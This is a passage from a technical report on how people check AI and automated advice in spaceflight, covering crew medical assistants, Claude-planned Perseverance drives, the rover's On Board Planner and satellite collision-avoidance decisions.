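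The experiment therefore moved both the decision and some of the evidence for it from the ground to the crew. It tested the crew and software together on real equipment, which no habitat on Earth can offer. But faults on real equipment are unpredictable, and 22 occasions is a small sample. Even a perfect record over 22 independent occasions would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13 percent.

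NASA's designers addressed part of this problem in a later station experiment. They simulated an equipment rack within the station's avionics so they could introduce many faults without damaging anything. The crew had to schedule an activity and perform it on the same day, work out its state when something went wrong, and decide whether to act. Such faults test whether astronauts understand the equipment. NASA would also need to make the software misdiagnose some of the faults to test whether astronauts can catch bad advice.

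These experiments continued older work on helping people interpret alarms. In 2011, NASA engineers built a prototype of the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS), which combined a model of the spacecraft with automated diagnosis. It was meant to trace a set of alarms to their root cause and show the operator which other equipment the fault affected. An operator who can see that chain of effects can check each step against the readings, which is harder when the system names only the fault.

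### Medical advice without a doctor

A crew member who isn't a doctor may find a medical diagnosis much harder to judge than a diagnosis of an air supply fault. A display shows the tank readings that contradict a wrong fault diagnosis, but the symptom that contradicts a wrong medical diagnosis may be one that only a clinician would think to look for.

NASA and Google are developing the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which Google Cloud describes as a proof of concept for missions that have no physician on board or only limited contact with Earth. The assistant uses language models, unlike Daphne, which matches signatures. According to AIwire (2025), it can work without any link to Earth by using onboard computing and stored references. It also saves each recommendation with a time stamp so that crews and doctors can review it later. A later review may not help the patient, but it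 could reveal errors that the assistant makes repeatedly.

Doctors assessed the assistant with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, which medical schools use to test students. They scored how it took a patient's history, reasoned about the symptoms and suggested care. AIwire gives its diagnostic accuracy in three test cases as 88 percent for an ankle injury, 80 percent for ear pain and 74 percent for flank pain. Since the examination awards marks for performance, these figures are probably closer to exam grades than to the share of patients the assistant would diagnose correctly.

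NASA's preliminary results also showed that the assistant scored better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes had difficulty with complex cases that depended on context. The weaker treatment scores matter because crews act on the treatment advice, and someone without medical training may assume that a convincing diagnosis comes with an equally good treatment.

Doctors judged the assistant's advice in the examination, but on a mission the crew's medical officer would have to judge it, possibly without a doctor's help. The doctors' scores measure how good the advice is. A separate trial would be needed to measure how often a medical officer notices bad advice. NASA could reuse the same three cases, replace some of the recommendations with wrong ones, and have people with a medical officer's training decide which to follow.

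In a simulated space mission, NASA worked with Google, Microsoft and the health-technology company Ejenta to connect a handheld ultrasound scanner to a medical data system and demonstrate diagnosis in real time. A scan could give a crew independent evidence about an AI assistant's diagnosis, but only if someone can interpret the image without relying on that assistant. A doctor on Earth could do this if the patient can wait for the reply.

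### What crews say they would accept

Crew members generally want AI to help them under their supervision. A survey about AI on long missions was sent to a specialised group of 123 people, and 25 replied. Most respondents had experience as astronauts or analog astronauts, and the respondents were generally familiar with AI. They strongly preferred collaboration between people and AI and consistently favoured AI as an assistant, and none wanted it to make decisions fully autonomously.

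The result is less clear for crews in general than for those 25 people. If they were a random sample, up to about 11 percent of the wider group could favour full autonomy. But they were volunteers, and the 98 people who did not reply may have different views. The answer may also depend on the decision. Astronauts already fly on rockets that can start an abort without their approval, so rejecting full autonomy in general doesn't mean they would insist on approving every action.

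Interviews can reveal more about why people hold these preferences. For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and 12 spaceflight experts to work out what crews would need from a voice assistant. Seven analog astronauts have also tried Harmony, an assistant that gives technical help, over four sessions in an ordinary setting and at the Mars Desert Research Station. That trial examined the users' experience, including how the harsher setting affected it. Such work can identify, before launch, a tool that crews would refuse to use. But an assistant that people enjoy using can still be wrong, and their enjoyment may make them less inclined to check its advice.

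The supervised assistant that crews prefer is safe only if the supervisors catch its mistakes, and HERA would be a good place to measure how often they do. Researchers could have Daphne give each crew member one wrong diagnosis late in the 45 days, after weeks of correct ones. A second wrong diagnosis would not be a fair test of an unsuspecting validator, since students in the AutoCAMS experiments were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen one. If 8 of 16 people caught the error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. With 16 of 32, the range would still be about 32 to 68 percent. When a crew decides together, four people produce a single result, so a useful estimate for whole crews would take many missions.

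## AI-planned drives on Mars and how engineers check them

Analog crews know that their faults are simulated, but in December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California had to check a generative model's advice for a real vehicle, the Perseverance rover on Mars. Anthropic's model Claude proposed the points the rover should drive through. JPL's rover drivers, who normally choose those points themselves, reviewed the proposal and changed part of it before sending it to the rover. These drives are the best-documented case of people validating a generative model's advice during a space mission.

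### An ordinary day's drive

The signal delay makes it impossible to steer Perseverance live. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the drivers instead study the terrain and the rover's condition, then sketch a route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A waypoint is a fixed location where the rover begins a new set of instructions. The drivers run the commands through a simulation, correct them and send them to the rover. They see the result only after the drive.

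They use orbital images, which cover the whole route, and images from the rover's cameras, which show the nearby ground in more detail. The orbital camera, HiRISE, resolves about 25 centimetres per pixel at best, according to *MARTIAN* (2026), a paper on simulating aerial views of Mars. A rock half a metre across therefore covers only about two pixels by two.

Between waypoints, the rover mostly finds its own way with AutoNav, its self-driving software. AutoNav takes stereo images, builds a three-dimensional map and selects the safest path toward the goal, as the project manager explained in Geo News' *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026). *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* (Landymore, 2025) reports that it can detect obstacles up to about 15 metres ahead. AutoNav is conventional software, pre-authorised to choose paths only inside "keep-in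 zones", and it must avoid the keepout zones that drivers mark in advance.

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of the rover's driving was autonomous. It also reports that, up to 11 December 2025, the rover had covered 75 percent of its distance in its most independent mode, which steers around obstacles, and 23 percent in a mode that follows a path sent from Earth. The 90 and 75 percent figures presumably count different things as autonomous.

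AutoNav can correct a route that looked fine in orbital images. Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* reports that in 2023 the rover drove 759 metres across a boulder field, rather than the straight-line 520 metres, to get around rocks that were absent from those images.

Loose ground is harder to detect, because AutoNav looks for hazards in the shape of the terrain. In late 2024 the team planned a climb up Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. They expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and the ground looked like terrain rovers had crossed before. But the wheels had very little grip, and many drives stopped early when the rover exceeded its slip limits. The experienced team had misjudged the ground from pictures, and they discovered the error only when the rover measured how far it was slipping.

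The drivers also override the rover's protections when they have a reason to. Perseverance tracks its progress by comparing successive images, and later that year this method failed repeatedly on a 75-metre stretch of featureless ground. After faults stopped two drives, the drivers disabled the standard protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres, and the rover got across. They had relied on design specifications showing that the rover could free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and on evidence that the ground was firm.

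Limits that are too strict can also keep the rover from using AutoNav. Engineers originally let AutoNav climb slopes of at most 16 degrees, based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. That was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 the rover could not use AutoNav because the terrain was too steep or too rocky. Engineers raised the limit after simulations showed that this would not harm overall performance. When they updated the driving software in August 2025, they had not finished testing it, because they had removed motors from the full-scale rover on Earth for another experiment. They kept the untested features switched off on Mars.

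### How Claude planned the route

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude planned the route for both drives, working as a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. JPL gave it HiRISE images and terrain slope data, and it identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples before laying out a continuous path.

Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* describes how JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised the result and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language. Human drivers also use this language (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), so the engineers could put Claude's plan through the same simulation as one of their own.

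A model that reviews its own route can find a waypoint too close to a boulder it has already identified, or a segment that doesn't connect to the next one. It is much less likely to find a hazard that the orbital images don't show.

People contributed more to the route than JPL's announcement suggests when it describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners". NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, an annotated map of the second drive, shows that rover drivers determined the first stretch from images of the ground ahead. It also distinguishes the path through Claude's waypoints from the one the rover took, and marks the keep-in zones that confined AutoNav. An earlier announcement from JPL (2025) says, more accurately, that the AI can "assist rover planners".

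Both drives succeeded, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability. Claude chose most of the waypoints, people revised them, and AutoNav handled the terrain as the rover reached it, so the results reflect all three together. A poor waypoint could have gone unnoticed if AutoNav had steered around a nearby hazard.

After the second drive, engineers could replay AutoNav's choices. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths the rover evaluated at each moment, so drivers can work out why it took one over the others. A similar record for Claude would have to link each waypoint to the features in the orbital image it was based on.

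### What half a million variables can test

Before transmitting the commands, the engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

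Checking compatibility is valuable with a language model because it can write a command that looks right but that the rover would reject or carry out differently than intended. This kind of simulation can also show whether the rover would tilt too far on the mapped slopes or end a segment somewhere other than planned.

The simulation's predictions about hazards can be only as good as its model of the ground. If the terrain map omits a rock, the simulated rover drives over the spot as if it were clear. If the map shows firm soil where the sand is loose, the simulation won't show the wheels slipping. Summerland Trail looked safe to people who knew the rover well, and a simulation based on the same assumption about the soil would have shown a safe climb.

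The number of variables is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the check was. Many of them must depend on the same few inputs, such as the shape of the terrain and the rover's starting position, so they are not half a million independent tests. Knowing how often the digital twin has approved a drive that then failed on Mars, and why, would be more informative. JPL could work this out from its years of drives.

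### The corridor between the ripples

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers found that Claude's plans needed only minor changes. In the one example Anthropic gives, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Images from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit, and the drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

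JPL's announcement does not describe the changes. It says Claude used the same images and data that human planners rely on, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account unless JPL meant only the orbital data.

The drivers caught an error if the original route would have taken the rover into the ripples; otherwise, they added a margin of safety to a sound plan. The drive doesn't show which, because the rover followed the revised route. Neither account gives the width of the corridor, the original waypoints or the likely error in the rover's position.

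A refinement seems more likely, since the drivers apparently kept the corridor Claude had chosen and specified the path through it more closely. But sand is a serious hazard that AutoNav might not have recognised in time. The Spirit rover got stuck in soft ground in 2009 and never drove again. JPL could estimate the risk by simulating the original waypoints many times on terrain built from the ground-level images, with small random errors in the rover's position, and counting how often its wheels reached the sand.

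The example also shows a difficulty in measuring validation. A reviewer can accept most of a plan and repair the rest, so a log that records only approvals and refusals would list both of these plans as approved and omit the correction. To estimate a detection rate, the drivers would have to record each change, the evidence that prompted it, and whether they made it for safety or for some other reason.

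The drivers could make this correction because they had ground-level images that Claude lacked, which gave them a partly independent check. If they had looked only at the orbital images, they could have found places where Claude had misread them, but probably not ripples that the images barely showed.

This advantage shrinks with distance. The rover's cameras show nearby ground best, and NASA's map shows that the drivers used them for the first stretch. Toward the end of a 246-metre drive, the drivers may have little more information than Claude did, and AutoNav works from the first close-up images of the ground.

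JPL could also give Claude the ground-level images, which would probably improve its routes. But the drivers would then have no evidence that Claude lacked, so the remaining errors would be harder for them to find. They might need to check the plan against something else, such as measurements of wheel slip on similar ground.

### Time saved and people to check

Anthropic says the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve their route-planning time. JPL's announcement gives no figure, although in it Vandi Verma, a JPL roboticist, speaks of longer drives with less work for operators. The actual saving will depend on how carefully people review the routes. Drivers will save little time if they study every segment as closely as if they were planning it from scratch. Just glancing at the map would save a great deal, but would make them much less likely to notice a bad waypoint.

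Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the mission's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by 53 percent. Some left because of layoffs and budget cuts, and the mission could replace only 40 percent of those it lost. A smaller team benefits more from the time that automated planning saves, but it also has fewer experienced people to recognise a bad plan.

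Anthropic lists reduced training time among the benefits. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies most directly here. Drivers learned to distrust ground like Summerland Trail by planning routes across it and seeing them fail. If new drivers mostly approve Claude's routes, they will get less of this experience, and they may need to plan some drives unaided to stay competent as reviewers.

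JPL does not seem to have made AI-planned drives routine. The work grew out of a "three-week challenge" in which a small team tried generative AI on a few operational tasks. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, Verma (2026) describes the team in October 2026 as still exploring how generative AI might propose ways to steer AutoNav, and mentions no AI-planned drives after the first two. *Roving on the Edge*, the technical paper on the rover's operations up to December 2025, does not discuss those two drives. The public evidence about how people checked Claude's routes therefore comes mainly from announcements by JPL and Anthropic.

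JPL could gather better evidence without adding risk on Mars. It could have Claude plan several hundred past drives from the data available at the time, then compare Claude's routes with the rocks and slippery ground that the rover met. Engineers could also move a few waypoints onto known hazards and see whether drivers noticed the errors in rehearsal.

The rover needs a precise position to drive a kilometre or more in one go. Engineers used to correct its position by comparing its images with orbital maps, but since February 2026 the rover has been able to do this itself. The processor it uses has at least 46 memory bits that can flip at random, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. In the first full test on Mars, one attempt failed and the next two gave identical positions. Repeating the calculation guards against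 random memory errors, but not against an error in the orbital map.

### Earlier planners: MAPGEN and AEGIS

JPL used automated planning long before it used Claude. From 2004, the teams operating the Spirit and Opportunity rovers drafted daily activity plans with MAPGEN, a program on Earth that arranged scientists' requests into a timetable that followed the rovers' operating rules. Planners could move activities, and the software adjusted the rest to keep within the rules. People approved the plan before it went to Mars, so MAPGEN, like Claude, had a human in the loop.

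Pre-authorised software called AEGIS moved a different decision from Earth to Mars, the choice of which rocks instruments observe. It analyses images on board the rover, and it ran on Opportunity and Curiosity before Perseverance. Nobody approves the individual rock, but a poor choice usually wastes only one observation.

| Software | What it chooses | Where it runs | What people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
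| MAPGEN | Timetable of a day's activities | Earth | The finished plan, after editing |
| AEGIS | Rocks to observe | Mars | The selection criteria |
| AutoNav | Path between waypoints | Mars | Waypoints, zones and safety limits |
| Claude, December 2025 | Waypoints | Earth | The finished route, after editing |
| On Board Planner | Timing of activities | Mars | Activities, priorities and limits |

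### The On Board Planner: rescheduling without asking

The On Board Planner has a larger role than AEGIS because it controls when the rover wakes, warms its motors, works and sleeps. It has run Perseverance's schedule since 5 October 2023 (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The planner is AI in the older sense of a planning algorithm and contains no language model.

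Before the rover had the On Board Planner, planners on Earth gave every activity a fixed start time. They could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be, so they usually overestimated and added a margin, according to JPL (2024). When an activity finished early, the rover stayed awake and idle, using energy. With the On Board Planner, it can start the next activity sooner or go back to sleep.

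People still decide what the rover should do. They send it a list of activities, with priorities and the times when each may run. The planner tracks the available energy and schedules the heating that the motors and instruments need before use. It reschedules when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. It can keep the rover awake longer, within limits, to finish a slow activity.

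*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as "priority-first" and non-backtracking. The planner places the most important activity first and never moves an activity it has already placed. Suppose a two-hour activity could start at 10:00 or at noon, and a less important one must run from 10:00 to noon. If the planner puts the two-hour activity at 10:00, it leaves out the less important one, although a more thorough search would have fitted in both.

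The engineers accepted such losses to get a planner that they could predict and test. The planner has to finish within a minute on the rover's main computer, which is far slower than a phone's and also runs critical software. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes other features that the team gave up to keep the planner predictable and testable. The team replaced one calculation with a look-up table so that it would always finish, and rejected a method that would have used time more efficiently because the gain didn't justify the extra testing.

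Requiring engineers on Earth to approve each new schedule would defeat the planner's purpose. Reich and Chien report an average of about 16 scheduling cycles per Martian day, and as many as 55. If each needed a 40-minute exchange with Earth, the rover would spend nearly 11 hours of an average day waiting for approval. The engineers therefore focused on testing the planner before it took control.

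Engineers began testing the rover's new scheduling software in October 2021. They can't test every possible day, because a small delay or a cold morning can change the schedule, which then changes later schedules. They tested individual functions, such as heating and waking, and then whole days. By then the rover had been on Mars for about 500 Martian days, and the team converted plans it had carried out into plans for the new software. They ran the tests on a series of systems, from a lightweight simulation to a full-scale rover on Earth.

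The engineers ran 182 test cases and filed 59 problem reports. They then ran three short trials of the planner on Mars between May and July 2023, and rehearsed operations with the rover on Earth in August. The first version for regular use focused on saving energy, and a later one could reorder activities more freely. The engineers tested the added functions while the simpler version was already running the rover.

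Real plans make good tests because they contain the awkward combinations that people request, but they cover only the places and seasons in which the rover has already operated. The team dropped a formal campaign of randomised tests because it had real data, though Reich and Chien acknowledge that one would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

By 29 January 2025, the planner had executed 257 plans over 429 Martian days. Engineers had recorded six anomalies in flight, about one every 70 Martian days, and none had forced them to return to fixed start times. If the plans count as independent trials, that record is consistent with at most about 1.2 percent of plans being bad enough to force a return. Nobody approves the planner's individual decisions, but its record is much stronger evidence of reliability than the two drives with Claude.

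Testing found 59 of the 65 known problems, or about 91 percent, before regular use. The true share is probably lower, because the total leaves out faults that have not yet appeared. A schedule that is safe but wasteful is especially easy to overlook, because nothing stops working.

Engineers can investigate such cases afterwards. The rover sends back a summary of each schedule, and a program on Earth can rerun the planner's code from the same starting conditions and show every step. A reviewer can then check whether the software followed its rules and whether the rules were sensible. A language model is harder to examine this way because it may propose a different route when rerun.

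The planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent, according to a paper reported in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Chien and colleagues at JPL also report a significant fall in idle time. Different terrain or scientific work could explain part of any change since 2023, so the estimated gain depends on how well the comparison accounts for them. Some improvement is to be expected, though, because the planner recovers time that people used to set aside in case an activity ran late.

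## Satellite collision avoidance: who approves the manoeuvre

Perseverance follows each new schedule without engineers' approval because a reply from Earth would take too long. Satellite operators can usually reach their spacecraft within hours, and many still have a person approve every collision-avoidance manoeuvre. They face these decisions often enough for approval to become routine. Most of the software that advises them calculates risk with fixed formulas, though newer tools add machine-learning models.

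### One alert, from message to burn

An alert starts with a conjunction data message, usually from the US military squadrons that track objects in orbit. The message gives the time of closest approach, the predicted positions and velocities of both objects, and the uncertainty in those predictions. About three updates a day usually follow for a week, and the uncertainty shrinks as the encounter approaches (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020, *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge*).

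Schaus, Weber and colleagues report in *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* that software at ESA's control centre in Germany calculates the collision probability twice. The first calculation uses the message's data for both objects, and the second uses ESA's own estimate of its satellite's orbit. The second is a partly independent check. It can expose an error in the satellite's position but not in the debris's position, which ESA still takes from the message.

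If the collision probability exceeds a threshold, the software generates a plan for an avoidance manoeuvre, such as a burn of about a centimetre per second, with or against the direction of flight, half an orbit before the encounter. The analyst can inspect a plot of how the probability changes with the size of the burn. The new orbit may bring the satellite too close to another object, so the analyst sometimes has to redesign the burn several times.

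The debris analysts meet the flight dynamics and mission operations teams, who decide "go" or "no-go". After a "go", controllers upload the commands and the satellite fires its thrusters at the programmed time. If later messages show that the danger has passed, controllers can still cancel the burn.

### From miss distance to probability

The probability depends on how close the objects should pass, how uncertain that prediction is, and how big they are. Analysts usually treat the encounter as instantaneous and picture it on a flat plane, with the possible miss positions spread in a bell curve around the predicted one. The probability of a collision is the share of that spread in which the two objects would touch. If the uncertainty σ is the same in every direction and much larger than the objects, then approximately

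*P* = (*R*² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²)

where *R* is the combined radius of the two objects and *d* is the predicted miss distance.

For a combined radius of 5 metres and a miss distance of 200 metres, the collision probability is about 1.7 in a million if σ is 50 metres, because only a large prediction error would bring the objects together. If σ is 140 metres, the probability rises to about 2.3 in 10,000. If σ is 1,000 metres, it falls to about 1.2 in 100,000, because the possible positions cover a much larger area. Doubling the combined radius roughly quadruples each figure.

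Analysts call the fall in collision probability in the last case "dilution". Poor data make the encounter look safer, so a low probability can mean either that the objects will almost certainly miss or that their positions are poorly known. ESA's software can also calculate the highest probability across all plausible levels of uncertainty, which helps an analyst tell these two situations apart.

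Many operators in low orbit manoeuvre when the probability of collision reaches 1 in 10,000. Uriot and colleagues report that ESA's missions in low orbit use thresholds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and usually start monitoring an event at a tenth of the threshold. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies a judgement that a collision would cost 10,000 times as much as a burn, assuming the burn removes the whole risk. An operator with little fuel, or with a satellite near the end of its life, could reasonably set a higher threshold.

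### Two alerts a week

A typical satellite in low orbit receives hundreds of alerts a week, and filtering leaves about two for an analyst to examine, according to ESA's *Software technologies supporting CREAM*, a project page covering 2021 to 2023. The analyst may have to weigh more than 20 parameters and constraints. ESA expected each satellite to need more than one avoidance manoeuvre a year, so its analysts examined up to about 100 alerts for each manoeuvre.

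The figure of two a week dates from 2019, and traffic has grown since. *Collision avoidance*, a page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that one US squadron generated about 600,000 conjunction messages a day in 2023, three times as many as in 2020. By April 2026, more than 12,000 active satellites were in low orbit. Analysts' workload has probably risen too, though it also depends on altitude and on how well the filters work.

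Analysts usually approve taking no action. Of 15,321 close approaches that ESA collected between 2015 and 2019, only 30 ended with a collision probability of at least 1 in 10,000. ESA left out the risk history before any avoidance manoeuvre, so the true share was somewhat higher. An analyst could still come to expect the risk to fall after each alert, and would usually be right.

### Six analysts and 30 alerts

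In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations* (2025), Ravi, Frueh and colleagues tested how consistently professionals make this decision. The six analysts came from five organisations: DLR, ESA, the Korea Aerospace Research Institute (KARI), and the companies GMV and HawkEye 360. Each had to choose "go" or "no-go" for the same 30 events, using data that stopped at least a day and a half before the encounter.

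The researchers adapted the events from ESA's historical data and made them riskier. They wanted cases near the thresholds and cases with strange trends, so analysts would disagree less about ordinary alerts than they did in the study.

Even so, all six analysts agreed on only 3 of the 30 events, and the number of "go" decisions per analyst ranged from 1 to 17.

| Analyst | "Go" decisions | A typical reason to choose "go" | Simulated collisions caught by a copy of the analyst's rules |
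|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Probability jumps or keeps rising | 40% |
| 2 | 9 | Miss distance near or below 100 metres | 51% |
| 3 | 14 | High probability and little vertical separation | 28% |
| 4 | 11 | Small, stable vertical separation | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | High probability, little separation and fairly precise data | 38% |
| 6 | 1 | Probability above 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

Different thresholds explain only part of the spread. One organisation used 1 in 1,000 and the others 1 in 10,000. But analysts 3 and 4 chose "go" about equally often and still agreed on only 37 percent of the events. If each had picked that many "go" events at random, they would have agreed on about half.

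Ravi and colleagues also combined the six answers, giving more weight to answers that analysts found clear-cut. The combined verdict was "go" for two events, "no-go" for 26 and a tie for two. Without Analyst 6, it was "go" for six events, so whether a satellite moved could depend on who was on the panel.

Computers already use fixed rules to handle most of the steps before the decision: screening for close approaches, projecting the orbits forward, calculating the risk and optimising a burn. The "go" or "no-go" decision relies on human judgement. Analysts differ most when the data are unstable, with some waiting for the trend to settle and others manoeuvring because it hasn't settled.

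Ravi and colleagues then wrote a set of rules to copy each analyst. Each set matched all 30 of its analyst's decisions, but the researchers had fitted the rules to those same decisions, and they acknowledge overfitting. The match is therefore not good evidence that a deterministic procedure could replace the analysts. A fair test would have the analysts judge new events and compare their answers with the rules' predictions.

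The researchers tested the copies on 1,600 new events, simulated so that the outcomes were known. Half were "collisions", defined as the objects passing within 50 metres of each other. The copies detected between 28 and 51 percent of these. The copy of Analyst 6, who chose "go" once, detected more than the copy of Analyst 3, who chose it 14 times. The analysts themselves did not judge the simulated events, so these are not their detection rates.

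### What a person adds to a threshold

When the data are stable and the probability is far from the threshold, a person adds very little. All 30 of Analyst 6's decisions match a single rule, which chooses "go" if any of the last three messages gives a probability above 1 in 1,000. An analyst who confirms the result of such a rule is only checking that the computer compared two numbers correctly. Three of the five organisations described the decision as deterministic and thought it could be automated. The other two thought automation might at least provide a filter or second opinion.

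People can add more when the assumptions behind a calculated collision probability fail. ESA's team faced this problem while lowering the orbit of Sentinel-1B, a radar satellite whose instrument had failed. Each batch of burns changed its speed by about 210 centimetres per second, and a typical error of 1.5 percent would shift its later position by about 8 kilometres a day. The software allowed for this error by increasing the uncertainty in the satellite's predicted position, which lowered the calculated probabilities and hid some dangerous encounters until after the burn.

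The engineers therefore added a worst-case calculation, which searched a realistic range of positions and uncertainties for the most dangerous combination. Schaus and colleagues report that it led them to change one batch of burns because of a conjunction they would otherwise have missed. In another case, the team warned flight controllers about a danger that never materialised. The engineers contributed mainly by recognising that the usual calculation was misleading and writing a better procedure, which software could then apply to every conjunction.

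This is a stronger argument for having experts oversee the system than for having one approve each alert. DLR defends manual decisions on the grounds that a mistake could destroy a satellite. That argument would be more convincing if analysts agreed about difficult cases. Some of their disagreement may be legitimate, because fuel and lost observations matter more for some missions than for others. Showing the same analysts the same alerts a few months later would help show how much of it is, since a change of mission policy could not explain why one person gave two different answers.

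### What learned models can predict

ESA hoped machine learning would help analysts anticipate how an alert would develop. From October to December 2019 it ran a contest in which 96 teams tried to predict the final collision risk from messages issued at least two days before the encounter. The scoring penalised missed dangers more heavily than false alarms.

In *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance* (2020), Flohrer, Merz and colleagues concluded that the mostly automated, off-the-shelf methods did not beat simple forecasts. They added that the simplest forecast, which assumes that the last known risk will stay the same, could be improved on. Part of the difficulty was a shortage of dangerous examples. Only 216 events met the contest's conditions and ended above even its low threshold of 1 in a million, and ESA needed 150 of those for the test.

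Simulation has since provided more examples. Ravi and colleagues trained a neural network on 6,400 simulated events and tested it on the same 1,600 events used to test the copies of the analysts. It caught 93 percent of the collisions and was right in 88 percent of all cases. The network had an advantage over the copies because only the network had trained on events of the same kind as those in the test.

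The network also recommended a manoeuvre for about 18 percent of the harmless events. In real alerts with a risk of 1 in 10,000, that rate would mean about 1,900 unnecessary burns for each collision avoided. Manoeuvring at every alert would mean nearly 10,000, so the network would still be much better, provided it did as well on real data as in the simulation. It relied mainly on the distances between the objects and hardly used the collision probability, so an analyst who checked its advice against the probability would often find them in conflict.

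Other models have more limited tasks. *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (2026) predicts the collision probability in the next message, using real messages received by a Turkish space institute. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) looks for chances to save fuel by manoeuvring early, and its developers tested it on historical messages. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that such tools help operators decide where to look but do not replace them.

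### Aeolus and Starlink 44

When two satellites on a collision course can both manoeuvre, even a good forecast doesn't settle which one should move. ESA and SpaceX faced this problem on 2 September 2019, when ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was due to pass dangerously close to Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first internet satellites. Gonzalo and Colombo's *On-board Collision Avoidance Applications Based on Machine Learning and Analytical Methods* dates the encounter to 2020, but ESA published its account on 3 September 2019.

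According to ESA (2019), its team contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, as the probability of a collision was rising. Within a day, SpaceX replied that it had no plan to act. The probability first passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, and ESA decided to raise Aeolus's orbit by 350 metres. Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter.

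SpaceX's failure to move its satellite seems to have been less deliberate than the refusal described in the Associated Press' *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019), because the company gave its answer while the risk was still low. It then failed to respond to later warnings, and blamed a fault in its paging system. A SpaceX official told SpaceNews that a three-day holiday weekend had also contributed. The company was bringing Starlink 44 down as a test, and the satellite's automatic avoidance was not active.

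ESA's approval process worked. Its staff saw the risk grow, prepared a burn and approved it in time. Communication failed between the human operators, who were negotiating by email. SpaceX's early reply was still useful, since ESA could plan its burn knowing that the other satellite would stay on course. If both operators had moved their satellites without telling each other, they could have steered them back towards each other.

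### CREAM and the division of authority

ESA had already proposed a programme to automate much of this work, Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM), which it started in 2020. The programme aims to help operators decide on manoeuvres, to coordinate operators, and to send commands later, when the data are better. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes a prototype, still on the ground, that issues alerts and designs avoidance manoeuvres for control teams to carry out.

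*Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) describes the two main parts. AutoCA assesses the risk, partly with models trained on past messages, and recommends a manoeuvre to the operator. AutoSTM works out which operator is responsible for moving and checks the proposed manoeuvre. If the operators disagree, it can start a negotiation or bring in a mediator. It would have given ESA and SpaceX a common place to follow the changing risk in 2019, but somebody at SpaceX would still have had to respond or have authorised the software to do so.

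The developers plan to test both parts in shadow operations. The 2025 comparison suggests that AutoCA could agree with one organisation's analyst and disagree with another's about the same event, so its rate of agreement would depend as much on the choice of analyst as on the software.

In *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*, Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues compare four ways of dividing the work for decisions made on board. They work on related ESA-funded projects and build on the results of CREAM.

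| Arrangement | On the ground | On the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Assess the risk, decide and design the burn | Carry out the burn |
| Refined decision | Design and upload a burn in advance | Recheck the risk, then carry out the burn or drop it |
| Refined choice of burn | Upload several possible burns | Recheck the risk and combine the burns as needed |
| On-board design | Regularly upload a catalogue of nearby objects | Assess the risk, decide and design the burn |

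They ruled out an arrangement in which the satellite designs a manoeuvre and people on the ground approve it. The satellite would have to wait for a ground station and a human decision, so the arrangement would save almost no time over the traditional process. In the three newer arrangements, people either pre-authorise the burns or the limits, or give no approval at all.

Gonzalo and Colombo proposed a further safeguard in 2021. A learned model would decide whether to manoeuvre, and a separate program would check that the command stayed within preset limits. The satellite's main computer would keep the final authority. The check could stop an excessively large burn but not an unnecessary one within the limits. It also could not catch a wrong decision not to manoeuvre, because there would be no command to check.

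### Starlink manoeuvres without case-by-case approval

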